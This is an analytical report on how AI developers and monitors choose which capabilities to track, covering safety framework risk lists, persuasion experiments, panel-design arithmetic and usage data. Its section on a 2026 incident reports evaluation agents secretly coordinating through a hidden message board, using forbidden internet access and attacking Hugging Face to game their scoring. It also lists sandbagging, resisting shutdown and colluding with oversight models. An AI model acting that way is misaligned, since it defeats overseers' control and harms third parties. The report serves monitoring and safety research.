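OpenAI decided that three domains meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tests models in these "tracked categories" before each major deployment and requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Capabilities that miss a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm, such as long-range autonomy, can become "research categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests.

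Unlike the other four criteria, "measurable" describes the state of testing rather than the harm, and a lack of tests does not make a danger smaller. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from the tracked list to the research list partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The criterion has a practical justification, since a threshold that nobody can test cannot trigger safeguards. But it also builds streetlight bias into the rule, because a domain with good tests qualifies more easily than an equally dangerous one without them.

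Google sets thresholds for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A fourth domain covers machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Google says it continues to look for other domains. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and listed cyber operations as still under investigation.

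The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to assess four named risks and to look for others their models might pose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the code, covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher bar for severe harm and does not list manipulation.

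| Framework | Domains with thresholds or risk tiers | Persuasion or manipulation | Provision for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Tracked, with four levels | Continual search for "unknown unknowns" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Outside the framework | Research categories, periodic review |
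| Google, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | Threshold, which Google calls exploratory | Continued assessment of other domains |
| OpenAI, under the EU code | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control | Listed, but without tiers | The code's duty to look for further risks |

OpenAI's list may change again. In August 2026 it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and its Astra model showed signs of critical cyber ability. The announcement concerns safeguards during training and does not mention the five criteria. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates to 2023, but the criteria and the three tracked domains date from April 2025. OpenAI still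 applied the existing thresholds in September, according to its *Path to Astra*, and does not appear to have published a replacement since.

### How persuasion left the list

The first framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December of that year, tracked domains separately because capabilities "do not necessarily" improve at the same rate. A rise in any one domain was enough to trigger its commitments. OpenAI rated persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could match:

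- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a typical person.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically.
- **Critical:** content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI undertook not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium.

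In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked list and did not make it a research category either. It said persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which criteria they failed. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would rely on its Model Spec (public rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

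Lack of a test was probably not the main obstacle, since researchers can measure persuasion with randomised experiments. The requirements that harm be severe and sudden seem more likely reasons. Propaganda usually works slowly, and it is hard to link a set number of deaths to a chatbot's arguments. States could also run influence campaigns long before 2021, which makes the "net new" requirement hard to meet.

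Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and a company representative told Axios that it had built new tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a baseline without AI or to an AI system with or without explicit steering, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. Google still calls the threshold exploratory.

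The EU code requires OpenAI to address manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory too. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but for manipulation it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A domain can therefore be on a list, even one with legal backing, without having a regular indicator.

### AI against expert persuaders

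*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November) gives the best evidence of how persuasive AI has become. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, in which AI systems competed against laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The human experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win £1,000 bonuses.

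In the first two experiments, AI changed people's attitudes by 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. Elite debaters changed attitudes by 6.0 points less than AI, and they still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against the AI that beat them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, trailed AI by 5.9 points.

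Speed and message length explain much of AI's lead. AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the coached debaters matched it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted it less well, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

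The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each of 2,888 participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about attitudes, 2,782 responded. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity experiment showed no effect from either AI or human persuaders. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention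 than most political messages get.

### What monitoring lost

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these results put AI above Medium in text conversations, since Medium is comparable to talking to a typical person. Nobody can tell whether they reach High, because the scale has no test for a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025. Before then, a High rating would have required it to hold a model back until safeguards reduced the risk.

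Researchers still largely know how persuasive AI is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI was more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants. But it is impossible to say whether AI overtook expert persuaders gradually or suddenly. Although Hackenburg and colleagues ran a large set of experiments, nobody has published results from the same persuasion test on each new leading model since 2023. Outside researchers also usually test models after release, whereas a developer can test them before.

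The substitutes OpenAI chose do not fill this gap. Misuse investigations find only people who are already using OpenAI's products to manipulate others. The Model Spec describes how models should behave, not how persuasive they could be if someone removed their safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and said its current models do not yet fully follow it.

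The follow-up results partly support OpenAI's decision, because the effect of a single conversation shrank by 85% in less than a year and is hard to call irremediable. But a fraudster needs the victim to act only once, and the donation experiment shows that AI can get people to act. OpenAI may well have applied its criteria correctly and still left a gap in monitoring, because it uses those criteria to decide which risks deserve binding safeguards. Measuring a domain is much less burdensome than restricting a product, so the bar for measuring it should be lower.

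Persuasion would also be fairly cheap to track. A monitor could have each new model hold scripted conversations, count its checkable claims automatically, and run a full experiment with people only when the count jumps. The count could mislead if people stop absorbing extra claims, so the monitor would need to check it against an experiment with people from time to time.

### The case for broad coverage, and the reply

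One argument for broad coverage is that a threat list selects domains by danger, so it can miss those improving fast enough to surprise people. Competition mathematics was among the fastest-improving domains METR measured in 2025, and none of the frameworks above lists it. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Requiring a threat model before tracking a domain is also awkward, because people often work out how a capability could cause harm only after seeing what systems can do, which broad measurement can show them.

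The usual reply is that broad coverage leaves too little effort for each domain. Tests for severe harms take a lot of work. OpenAI uses versions of its models that almost never refuse, gives them the best available tools, and sometimes commissions experts or laboratory studies. It still treats a single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone who divides the same budget among twenty domains can do little of this in each, and may record a low score because the test was poor.

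Monitoring more domains also produces more false alarms. If each domain independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, monitoring six domains gives a 26% chance of at least one, and monitoring twenty gives a 64% chance. Staff have to spend time checking each alarm, and they have no threshold for deciding how to respond to a jump in an unlisted domain.

The reply is strongest when a monitor has to decide whether a model has crossed a particular danger threshold. Shallow tests are better at spotting surges than the reply implies, because a small test can reveal a large jump and a constant error in the scores does not hide it. Broad tests can be shallow as long as someone follows up a jump with a deeper test.

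### When a threat list beats chance

A simple model shows how good a threat list has to be. Suppose there are 20 domains, 6 of them on the threat list, and one of the 20 is about to jump. Call p the chance that it is on the list, and assume that all listed domains are equally likely to be the one, as are all unlisted domains. A test slot then catches the jump with probability

listed domain: p ÷ 6

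unlisted domain: (1 − p) ÷ 14

The two are equal when 14p = 6(1 − p), which gives p = 6/20, or 30%.

| Chance that the jump is on the list (p) | Catch per listed slot | Catch per unlisted slot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 11.7% | 2.1% |

Six domains picked at random would have a 30% chance of including the one that jumps, so the list is useful if it does better than that, even if it misses most jumps. At p = 50%, half of all jumps happen outside the list, but monitoring a listed domain is still more than twice as likely to catch a jump as monitoring an unlisted one.

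The existing lists plausibly do better than chance at including the domains where abilities jump. Cyber ability is on every list in the table and has grown very quickly. OpenAI and Google both track AI research, which developers work hard on. But this evidence comes from domains that people were already measuring, so it can't show how many jumps the lists missed.

### Harm, blind spots and correlated domains

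The model so far treats every jump as equally important. If missing a jump in a listed domain does H times as much harm as missing one elsewhere, the break-even point becomes

p = 6 ÷ (6 + 14H)

It falls from 30% to 12.5% with H = 3, and to about 4% with H = 10. A list of truly dangerous domains can therefore be the better choice even if it predicts jumps worse than a random draw.

Two things weaken this result. First, others may already be watching the listed domains. If developers would catch 80% of those jumps themselves, an outside monitor's slot there adds only a fifth as much. With H = 3, the effective weight is then 0.6 and the break-even point rises to about 42%, so an independent body has more reason than a developer to look beyond the list. Second, the same people usually write the list and judge the harm, so an unlisted domain gets a low weight partly because nobody has studied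 it. The weight OpenAI gave persuasion dropped between December 2023 and April 2025, while its models kept improving.

Agreement between several lists can also mislead, because developers may overlook the same dangers. Suppose each of three developers has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular danger. If they work independently, all three overlook it only 2.7% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole field fails to imagine the danger, and that otherwise each developer independently misses it 12.5% of the time. Each still has a 30% chance of overlooking it, but all three now do so about 20% of the time. Developers certainly share some ideas, since OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria and Google's framework refers to those of other companies. Threat modellers from outside the AI field, such as fraud investigators or nurses, would probably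 add more than another AI developer.

Correlation between domains strengthens the case for spreading the tests. Put the 20 domains into five groups of four, and suppose the six listed domains fall into two of the groups, three in each. Such clustering is realistic, since cyberattacks and AI research both depend on coding. Let p be 50%, and let q be the chance that a jump in an unwatched domain also shows up in a watched domain of the same group. A panel of the six listed domains catches the jump with probability 50% + 7% × q. A second panel has three listed domains, with at least one from each of their two groups, and one domain from each of the other three groups. It catches the jump with probability 36% + 64% × q.

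The spread-out panel catches more jumps than the list once q exceeds 25%. At q = 50%, it catches 68% of them, compared with 54% for the list. So a list that clearly beats chance can still be a poor panel if its domains are closely related. Nobody has measured q, but the tests of whether the abilities in a domain improve together would also provide an estimate.

### Mixed designs

A mixed design keeps a permanent core of domains chosen by threat and uses the remaining slots for a rotating sample of the other domains. The table shows the chance that the jump occurs in a domain tested that quarter, for three ways of using eight slots in the 20-domain model without correlated groups.

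| Panel of eight slots | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six listed domains, two rotating slots | 31% | 57% | 83% |
| Three listed domains, five rotating slots | 36% | 47% | 58% |
| Eight random domains | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The middle option is not the best in any column. In this model, a monitor should always fill the more valuable kind of slot first, so uncertainty about p is not by itself a reason to choose the middle option. If p is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the first panel has the highest average, at 57%.

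Two other reasons do support a mixture. Domains are correlated, so the sixth listed domain usually adds less than the first unlisted one from a new group. A rotating sample also lets the monitor learn whether the threat list works, because it eventually reaches the unlisted domains and the monitor can count jumps on and off the list. Someone who tests only listed domains will see jumps only there and may conclude that the list is excellent. Judging the list this way takes time. If three of the first eight jumps are on the list, the best estimate of p is 38%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 76%, which is too wide to show whether the list beats chance.

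Parts of such a design already exist. OpenAI's 2023 framework combined detailed tests in four domains with an ongoing search for unknown risks, and gave a dedicated team the job of proposing new categories. But that search relied on research developments and observed misuse, and did not include regular tests outside the four domains. Google uses general benchmarks to help decide when a new version of a model needs a full assessment of its dangerous capabilities. This makes good use of broad data, but the assessment covers only the listed domains, so a surge in another domain could trigger an assessment that doesn't examine it.

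A mixed panel also needs rules for moving domains between its parts. If capability jumps in a rotating domain and the domain turns out to pose a serious threat, it should join the core. If a core domain's threat model is no longer convincing, the domain should return to the rotation rather than be dropped. With six core domains and two rotating slots, each rotating domain comes up once every seven quarters. That is slow, but if OpenAI had moved persuasion into such a rotation in April 2025, it would have had a new reading by early 2027 at the latest, and sooner if the claim count had jumped.

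## Tracking general abilities or subject areas

The panels so far mostly cover particular areas, such as cyber or persuasion. A monitor can also give a place on the panel to a cross-cutting capability, one that raises performance in many areas. A system that can keep to a plan for a week could do so in a cyberattack, a court case or a laboratory project. One indicator of that ability gives some information about all three, though less than testing each directly.

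### The abilities that experts and developers name

When AISI interviewed experts about the limits of current AI, they named abilities rather than subjects. AISI's summary of its report describes six of the eight limitations and suggests signs of progress on each.

| Ability | Possible sign of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in competitions that people have to judge |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons outside software engineering |
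| Complex environments | Field trials, such as putting a model in charge of a vending machine |
| Reliability | Tests of invented facts and of long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability, or learning on the job | Memory tests, and models that update themselves from new examples |
| Original insight | A larger share of AI-generated hypotheses that prove correct |

Four of the five research categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also cut across subjects:

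- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee it

The fifth category, nuclear and radiological threats, is a subject.

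Sandbagging, in which a model holds back in tests, depends on the model's awareness of being tested. It deserves an indicator because it makes every other indicator read too low.

General abilities fit badly into a framework whose five selection criteria start from a specific harm, because an ability such as autonomy contributes to many harms but causes none by itself. OpenAI's proposed responses to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards reflect this, since they apply only if a model already rates High or Critical in a tracked category. A jump in autonomy alone would trigger neither response.

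### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turn general abilities into measurements that apply to any written task. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), works as follows:

1. **Rate the tasks.** A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on 18 scales of demand, from 0 to "5 or above", using a written guide with three sample questions per level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes a person. A question about where someone will look for an object that was moved behind her back might rate 4 on social understanding and 0 on quantitative reasoning.
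2. **Test a model.** The researchers run the model on all the questions and record which ones it gets right.
3. **Estimate its abilities.** For each scale and level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate the success rate. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.
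4. **Predict new results.** They train a small statistical program on that model's results. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and its output is the chance of success.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The ratings show that the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4.

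Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at 0.86 on average.

The program's predictions were measured in two ways. Discrimination is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

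| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

On unfamiliar tasks, a much larger program trained on the text of the questions reached only 0.79. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its performance dropped sharply.

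The last row of the table applies to domains without a benchmark. A monitor could collect 200 real nursing tasks, have a language model rate them, and estimate how many each leading system could do, without anyone writing an answer key or grading work. Calibration matters more than discrimination here because the monitor wants to know what share of nursing tasks a system can handle, not which ones. An average error of 4 points is small enough to detect a large jump, although the error for a single domain could be much bigger.

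The method is weakest in the domains where it is most needed. Predictions for nursing or negotiation would depend heavily on the scale for social understanding, but most of the 20 benchmarks required no social understanding, and the estimates on that scale rest on only about 300 questions. The first version also covers only text, and few of its tasks require a system to act step by step. Discrimination on unfamiliar benchmarks fell more for models that reason at length before answering (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (by 0.01 to 0.06), and the leading models now reason this way.

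OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, got 84% of the questions right, and even at demand level 5 the best models had success rates well above zero, so the scales need harder questions before they can measure current systems. The ADeLe Team says that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and has asked other researchers to help build new versions. Until then, a monitor could use ADeLe to decide which untested domain to examine next, and should confirm any predicted jump with human graders.

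### When a general gain moves a subject

Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length. The reasoning models were also better at picking out relevant information and at social understanding, even in versions with only 7 billion parameters. So when a model seems to have improved in mathematics and logic, its social skills may have improved too, although this is tentative because there were few social questions.

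Claude Mythos Preview is a more consequential example. Its cyber skill alarmed Anthropic so much that the company limited its release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If that is right, a general gain produced one of the most dangerous capability jumps of 2026.

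Outsiders can check part of this account. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to write working attacks a "step-change". AISI tested the model independently and also found a step up, but the field was already improving quickly, so some of the gain would have come anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a leap on many benchmarks at once, which fits a general cause, though separate training for each benchmark could have produced the same pattern.

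Only Anthropic can verify the claim about training, because only it knows what the training data contained. Even if the claim is accurate, cyber is closely related to coding. A model that learns to fix faults in software also learns to find them, which is a large part of attacking software. The case is good evidence that gains spread between related subjects, but much weaker evidence that they spread to distant ones such as persuasion.

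AISI has tested cyber skills since 2023, so it could measure the jump directly. Someone tracking only coding and autonomy would have seen a change but not how much it had raised the risk of cyberattacks. However, if the gain was general, it may also have improved abilities in subjects that had no test. A sensible rule is to test all rotating domains after a large jump in a general ability, without waiting for their turns.

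### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity evaluation on several of its models, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered how to leave each other messages in a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

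Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored answers. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not included, so the attack did not raise their scores.

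The agents divided up the work. One coordinator issued about 10% of all assignments made while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall. Agents also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part.

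An evaluation of separate agents can therefore underestimate what a group of them can do, even in a subject as closely watched as cyber.

#### Whether anyone tracked coordination

OpenAI's framework had no category for coordination between agents. Its category for undermining safeguards includes collusion with oversight models, which differs from cooperation among agents doing similar work. The cybersecurity category covers part of the danger, warning that a model able to act autonomously and get around sandboxes (isolated test computers) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks.

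The lists discussed earlier from Google, Anthropic and the EU's code of practice have no heading for coordination either, but tests under the broad headings "misalignment" and "loss of control" could include it. Companies may also have run unpublished tests, so the evidence shows only that coordination was missing as a named domain.

The first known message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders of the security response did not know about the board. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and evaluations resumed. Within days the agents had set up a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company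 missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

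Coordination therefore had no indicator, but that was not the main cause of the incident. People at OpenAI saw the behaviour, and the company had tools that could detect it, but it failed to apply the tools or pass on the observations. Adding "coordination" to a list of domains to monitor would not have fixed either problem.

An indicator could still have helped. OpenAI later analysed one of the training runs behind the model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent as the run went on. A chart of that rate in June would have shown a trend, which is harder to dismiss than one strange event. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents trained to cooperate through an approved tool kept cooperating in settings without one. If so, this is another case of training in one setting changing behaviour in others, but the explanation comes only from OpenAI,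 and METR's investigation did not cover it.

The incident also shows that a monitor needs to measure what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A test of coordination would therefore need two parts:

- **Ability:** how much better agents do together than apart. If ten separate agents solve 30 of 100 tasks between them, and ten that share notes solve 45, cooperation multiplies their results by 1.5.
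- **Tendency:** how often agents contact one another when nobody has given them permission or a tool to do so.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. The Next Web reports that another system, which monitors a model's internal activity, adds about 20% to computing costs. Both apply whatever subject the models are working on.

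### Whether a general ability can be isolated

One objection to tracking general abilities is that nobody can test planning without giving the plan a subject. METR's time horizon, for example, measures performance on long tasks, but mostly on software tasks. Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty. Very few of their questions involved only one kind of demand, and their scale for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other scales.

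Subject tests also measure a mix of abilities. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the abilities and fields of knowledge that the designers say the benchmark measures and those that its questions require. It then calculated what share of all the items on either list appeared on both. The highest share was 40%, for a benchmark of university science problems, and the share was 0% for nine of the 14. A low score on a law exam may therefore reflect poor reading rather than poor knowledge of law.

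Monitors can partly separate an ability from a subject by testing the same ability in several subjects. If a system's time horizon doubles in software, law and laboratory planning, the cause is probably general, but if it doubles only in software, the cause is probably specific to software.

A small model shows when this effort pays. Suppose a single general ability explains half the variance in how fast twenty subjects improve, and the rest is particular to each subject. A clean indicator of the ability leaves 50% of the variance unexplained in every subject without its own test. A panel of m subjects also gives an indirect estimate of the general ability, and it leaves the following share unexplained in each subject outside the panel:

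1 − m × 0.5² ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × 0.5)

The table gives the unexplained share averaged over all twenty subjects, counting tested subjects as 0%.

| Places in the panel | All subjects | One general ability, the rest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 44% | 40% |
| 10 | 27% | 28% |

A general indicator is valuable in a very small panel but makes almost no difference in a panel of ten, because ten subjects rising together already reveal a general gain. The right-hand column assumes that the indicator measures general ability and not skill in one subject. If a monitor tests long-horizon ability only on software, the indicator works like one more subject, and the left-hand column applies.

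### Whether harm depends on subject knowledge

Another objection is that general ability is harmless unless an attacker also knows about viruses or networks. Zhou and colleagues' results support the assumption that ability and knowledge are separate, since reasoning and knowledge improved for different reasons and one can rise without the other. Each can be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | High subject knowledge | Low subject knowledge |
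|---|---|---|
| **High general ability** | Both tests raise an alarm. The system knows what to do and can carry it through. | Only the ability test raises an alarm. Harm is unlikely until the system gains the knowledge. |
| **Low general ability** | Only the subject test raises an alarm. The system can advise a capable person but cannot finish the work alone. | Neither test raises an alarm, and there is little danger. |

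Tracking only subjects misses systems that have strong general abilities but lack specialist knowledge. Such a system can become dangerous quickly if a developer or user supplies the knowledge, for instance by connecting it to a collection of technical documents. Tracking only abilities misses systems that have the expertise but rely on a person for persistence. The laboratory trial with novices showed that this second danger can be smaller than test scores suggest.

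A monitor should not replace subject tests with general ones, but subject tests alone can miss progress in systems that already have expert knowledge. Suppose a system has expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and networks but cannot work unaided for more than an hour. It has already triggered the alarms for all three subjects. If a new version could work unaided for a week, it would become more capable in all three at once, but its subject test scores would not change. This situation is becoming more realistic, since leading models already far surpass human experts on AISI's biology questions. As more subject tests reach their limits, it becomes more important to have at least one measure of how long systems can work unaided, tested in those same subjects.

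## What usage data show about advancing domains

Benchmarks measure AI systems only on tasks that somebody chose to test. Usage records show what people ask AI systems to do, including tasks that no benchmark covers. AI companies publish statistics from their usage records, which a monitor can use to find domains that need a test.

### From conversations to statistics

Companies can't publish their users' conversations, so most usage studies follow roughly these steps:

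1. The company draws a sample of conversations. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) used 1 million, from 5 to 12 February 2026.
2. Software removes names and other identifying details.
3. A language model labels each conversation, for example by topic or by whether it concerns work.
4. The researchers match the labels to a list of work tasks, usually O*NET's, and add up the results by occupation.
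5. They publish totals, and leave out or merge groups with too few people.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The researchers used five automated classifiers to classify messages, the most detailed of which has 333 categories of work activity. No researcher read a message, and the paper gives no totals for groups of fewer than 100 users.

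Minimum group sizes protect users' privacy, but they also delay warnings. Suppose a company reports only tasks with at least 100 users, and a new kind of task starts with 10 users and doubles every month. It reaches the minimum after a little over three months. If the company analyses only 1% of users and applies the same minimum to that sample, the task needs 10,000 users, which takes ten months. The company can see the smaller numbers earlier, so an outside monitor could ask it to report that a category is growing without giving details.

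Labelling errors can hide growth in the use of a task. Suppose a task makes up 0.1% of conversations and the classifier wrongly assigns another 0.5% of conversations to it. If real use doubles, the measured share rises only from 0.6% to 0.7%.

### The main studies

Anthropic's Economic Index reports regularly on the use of Claude models. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced one-week samples with continuous ones, which show usage by the hour. That edition seems to be the latest, since in mid-November the index page still gave June as its last update.

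OpenAI publishes quarterly ChatGPT statistics under the name Signals, including *From asking to doing* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) examines instructions that people write for AI agents and share on GitHub.

| Study | Data | One result |
|---|---|---|
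| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer accounts, November 2022 to July 2025 | Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 million conversations, one week in February 2026 | Computing and mathematics made up 35% of chat conversations |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous samples, spring 2026 | 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork produced an identifiable output |
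| OpenAI, August 2026 | Individual ChatGPT accounts, April to June 2026 | Multimedia made up 7.8% of messages |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex use up to June 2026 | Weekly users rose more than fivefold in five months |
| Lee and colleagues | 887,568 sets of agent instructions, collected in July 2026 | Programmers' tasks matched the instructions most closely |

The size of the ChatGPT sample is unclear because OpenAI's summary gives 1.5 million conversations, while Harvard's gives about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. Microsoft has also studied its Copilot assistant and, according to Lee and colleagues, found that people mostly use it for information work.

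### New tasks, delegation and longer tasks

Usage data can reveal growing activities that have no established benchmark. Anthropic found that two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of traffic through its API (the interface that software developers use) between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other was monitoring financial markets and proposing investments. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer ChatGPT accounts.

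Sales outreach is worth monitoring because it is close to persuasion, which no developer publicly tests on every new model. But a doubled share of API traffic could come from a few customers launching automated services, and it doesn't show that the emails persuade anyone. The sensible response is to test how well models do sales outreach.

Usage data also show how much work people delegate. In Claude's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task.

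Delegation is not rising everywhere. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of automated use in Anthropic's API fell sharply, and people on Claude's chat site worked with the model slightly more collaboratively.

Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. Among the individual users they sampled, the share who sent at least one request for a task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For tasks of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

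Part of this rise could come from people sending more requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an eight-hour task. A user who sends 21 requests a month has a 2.1% chance of sending at least one such task, and a user who sends 296 has a 25.6% chance. So a fourteenfold increase in requests would produce the whole rise without any change in the mix of tasks. An increase that large is unlikely, but a smaller one would explain some of the rise. The share of all requests that are long tasks would be a better indicator.

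The figures also count what people ask for, whether or not Codex succeeds. Anthropic does estimate success, but by asking Claude about the transcripts (*Economic primitives*, 2026). A long request is therefore weaker evidence of capability than a long task that a person has checked.

### Instructions that people share for agents

Writing a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent, takes more effort than asking a chatbot about a task once out of curiosity, and it suggests that the writer expects an agent to do the task repeatedly. Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub projects and removed those that were unusable, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work, which left 887,568.

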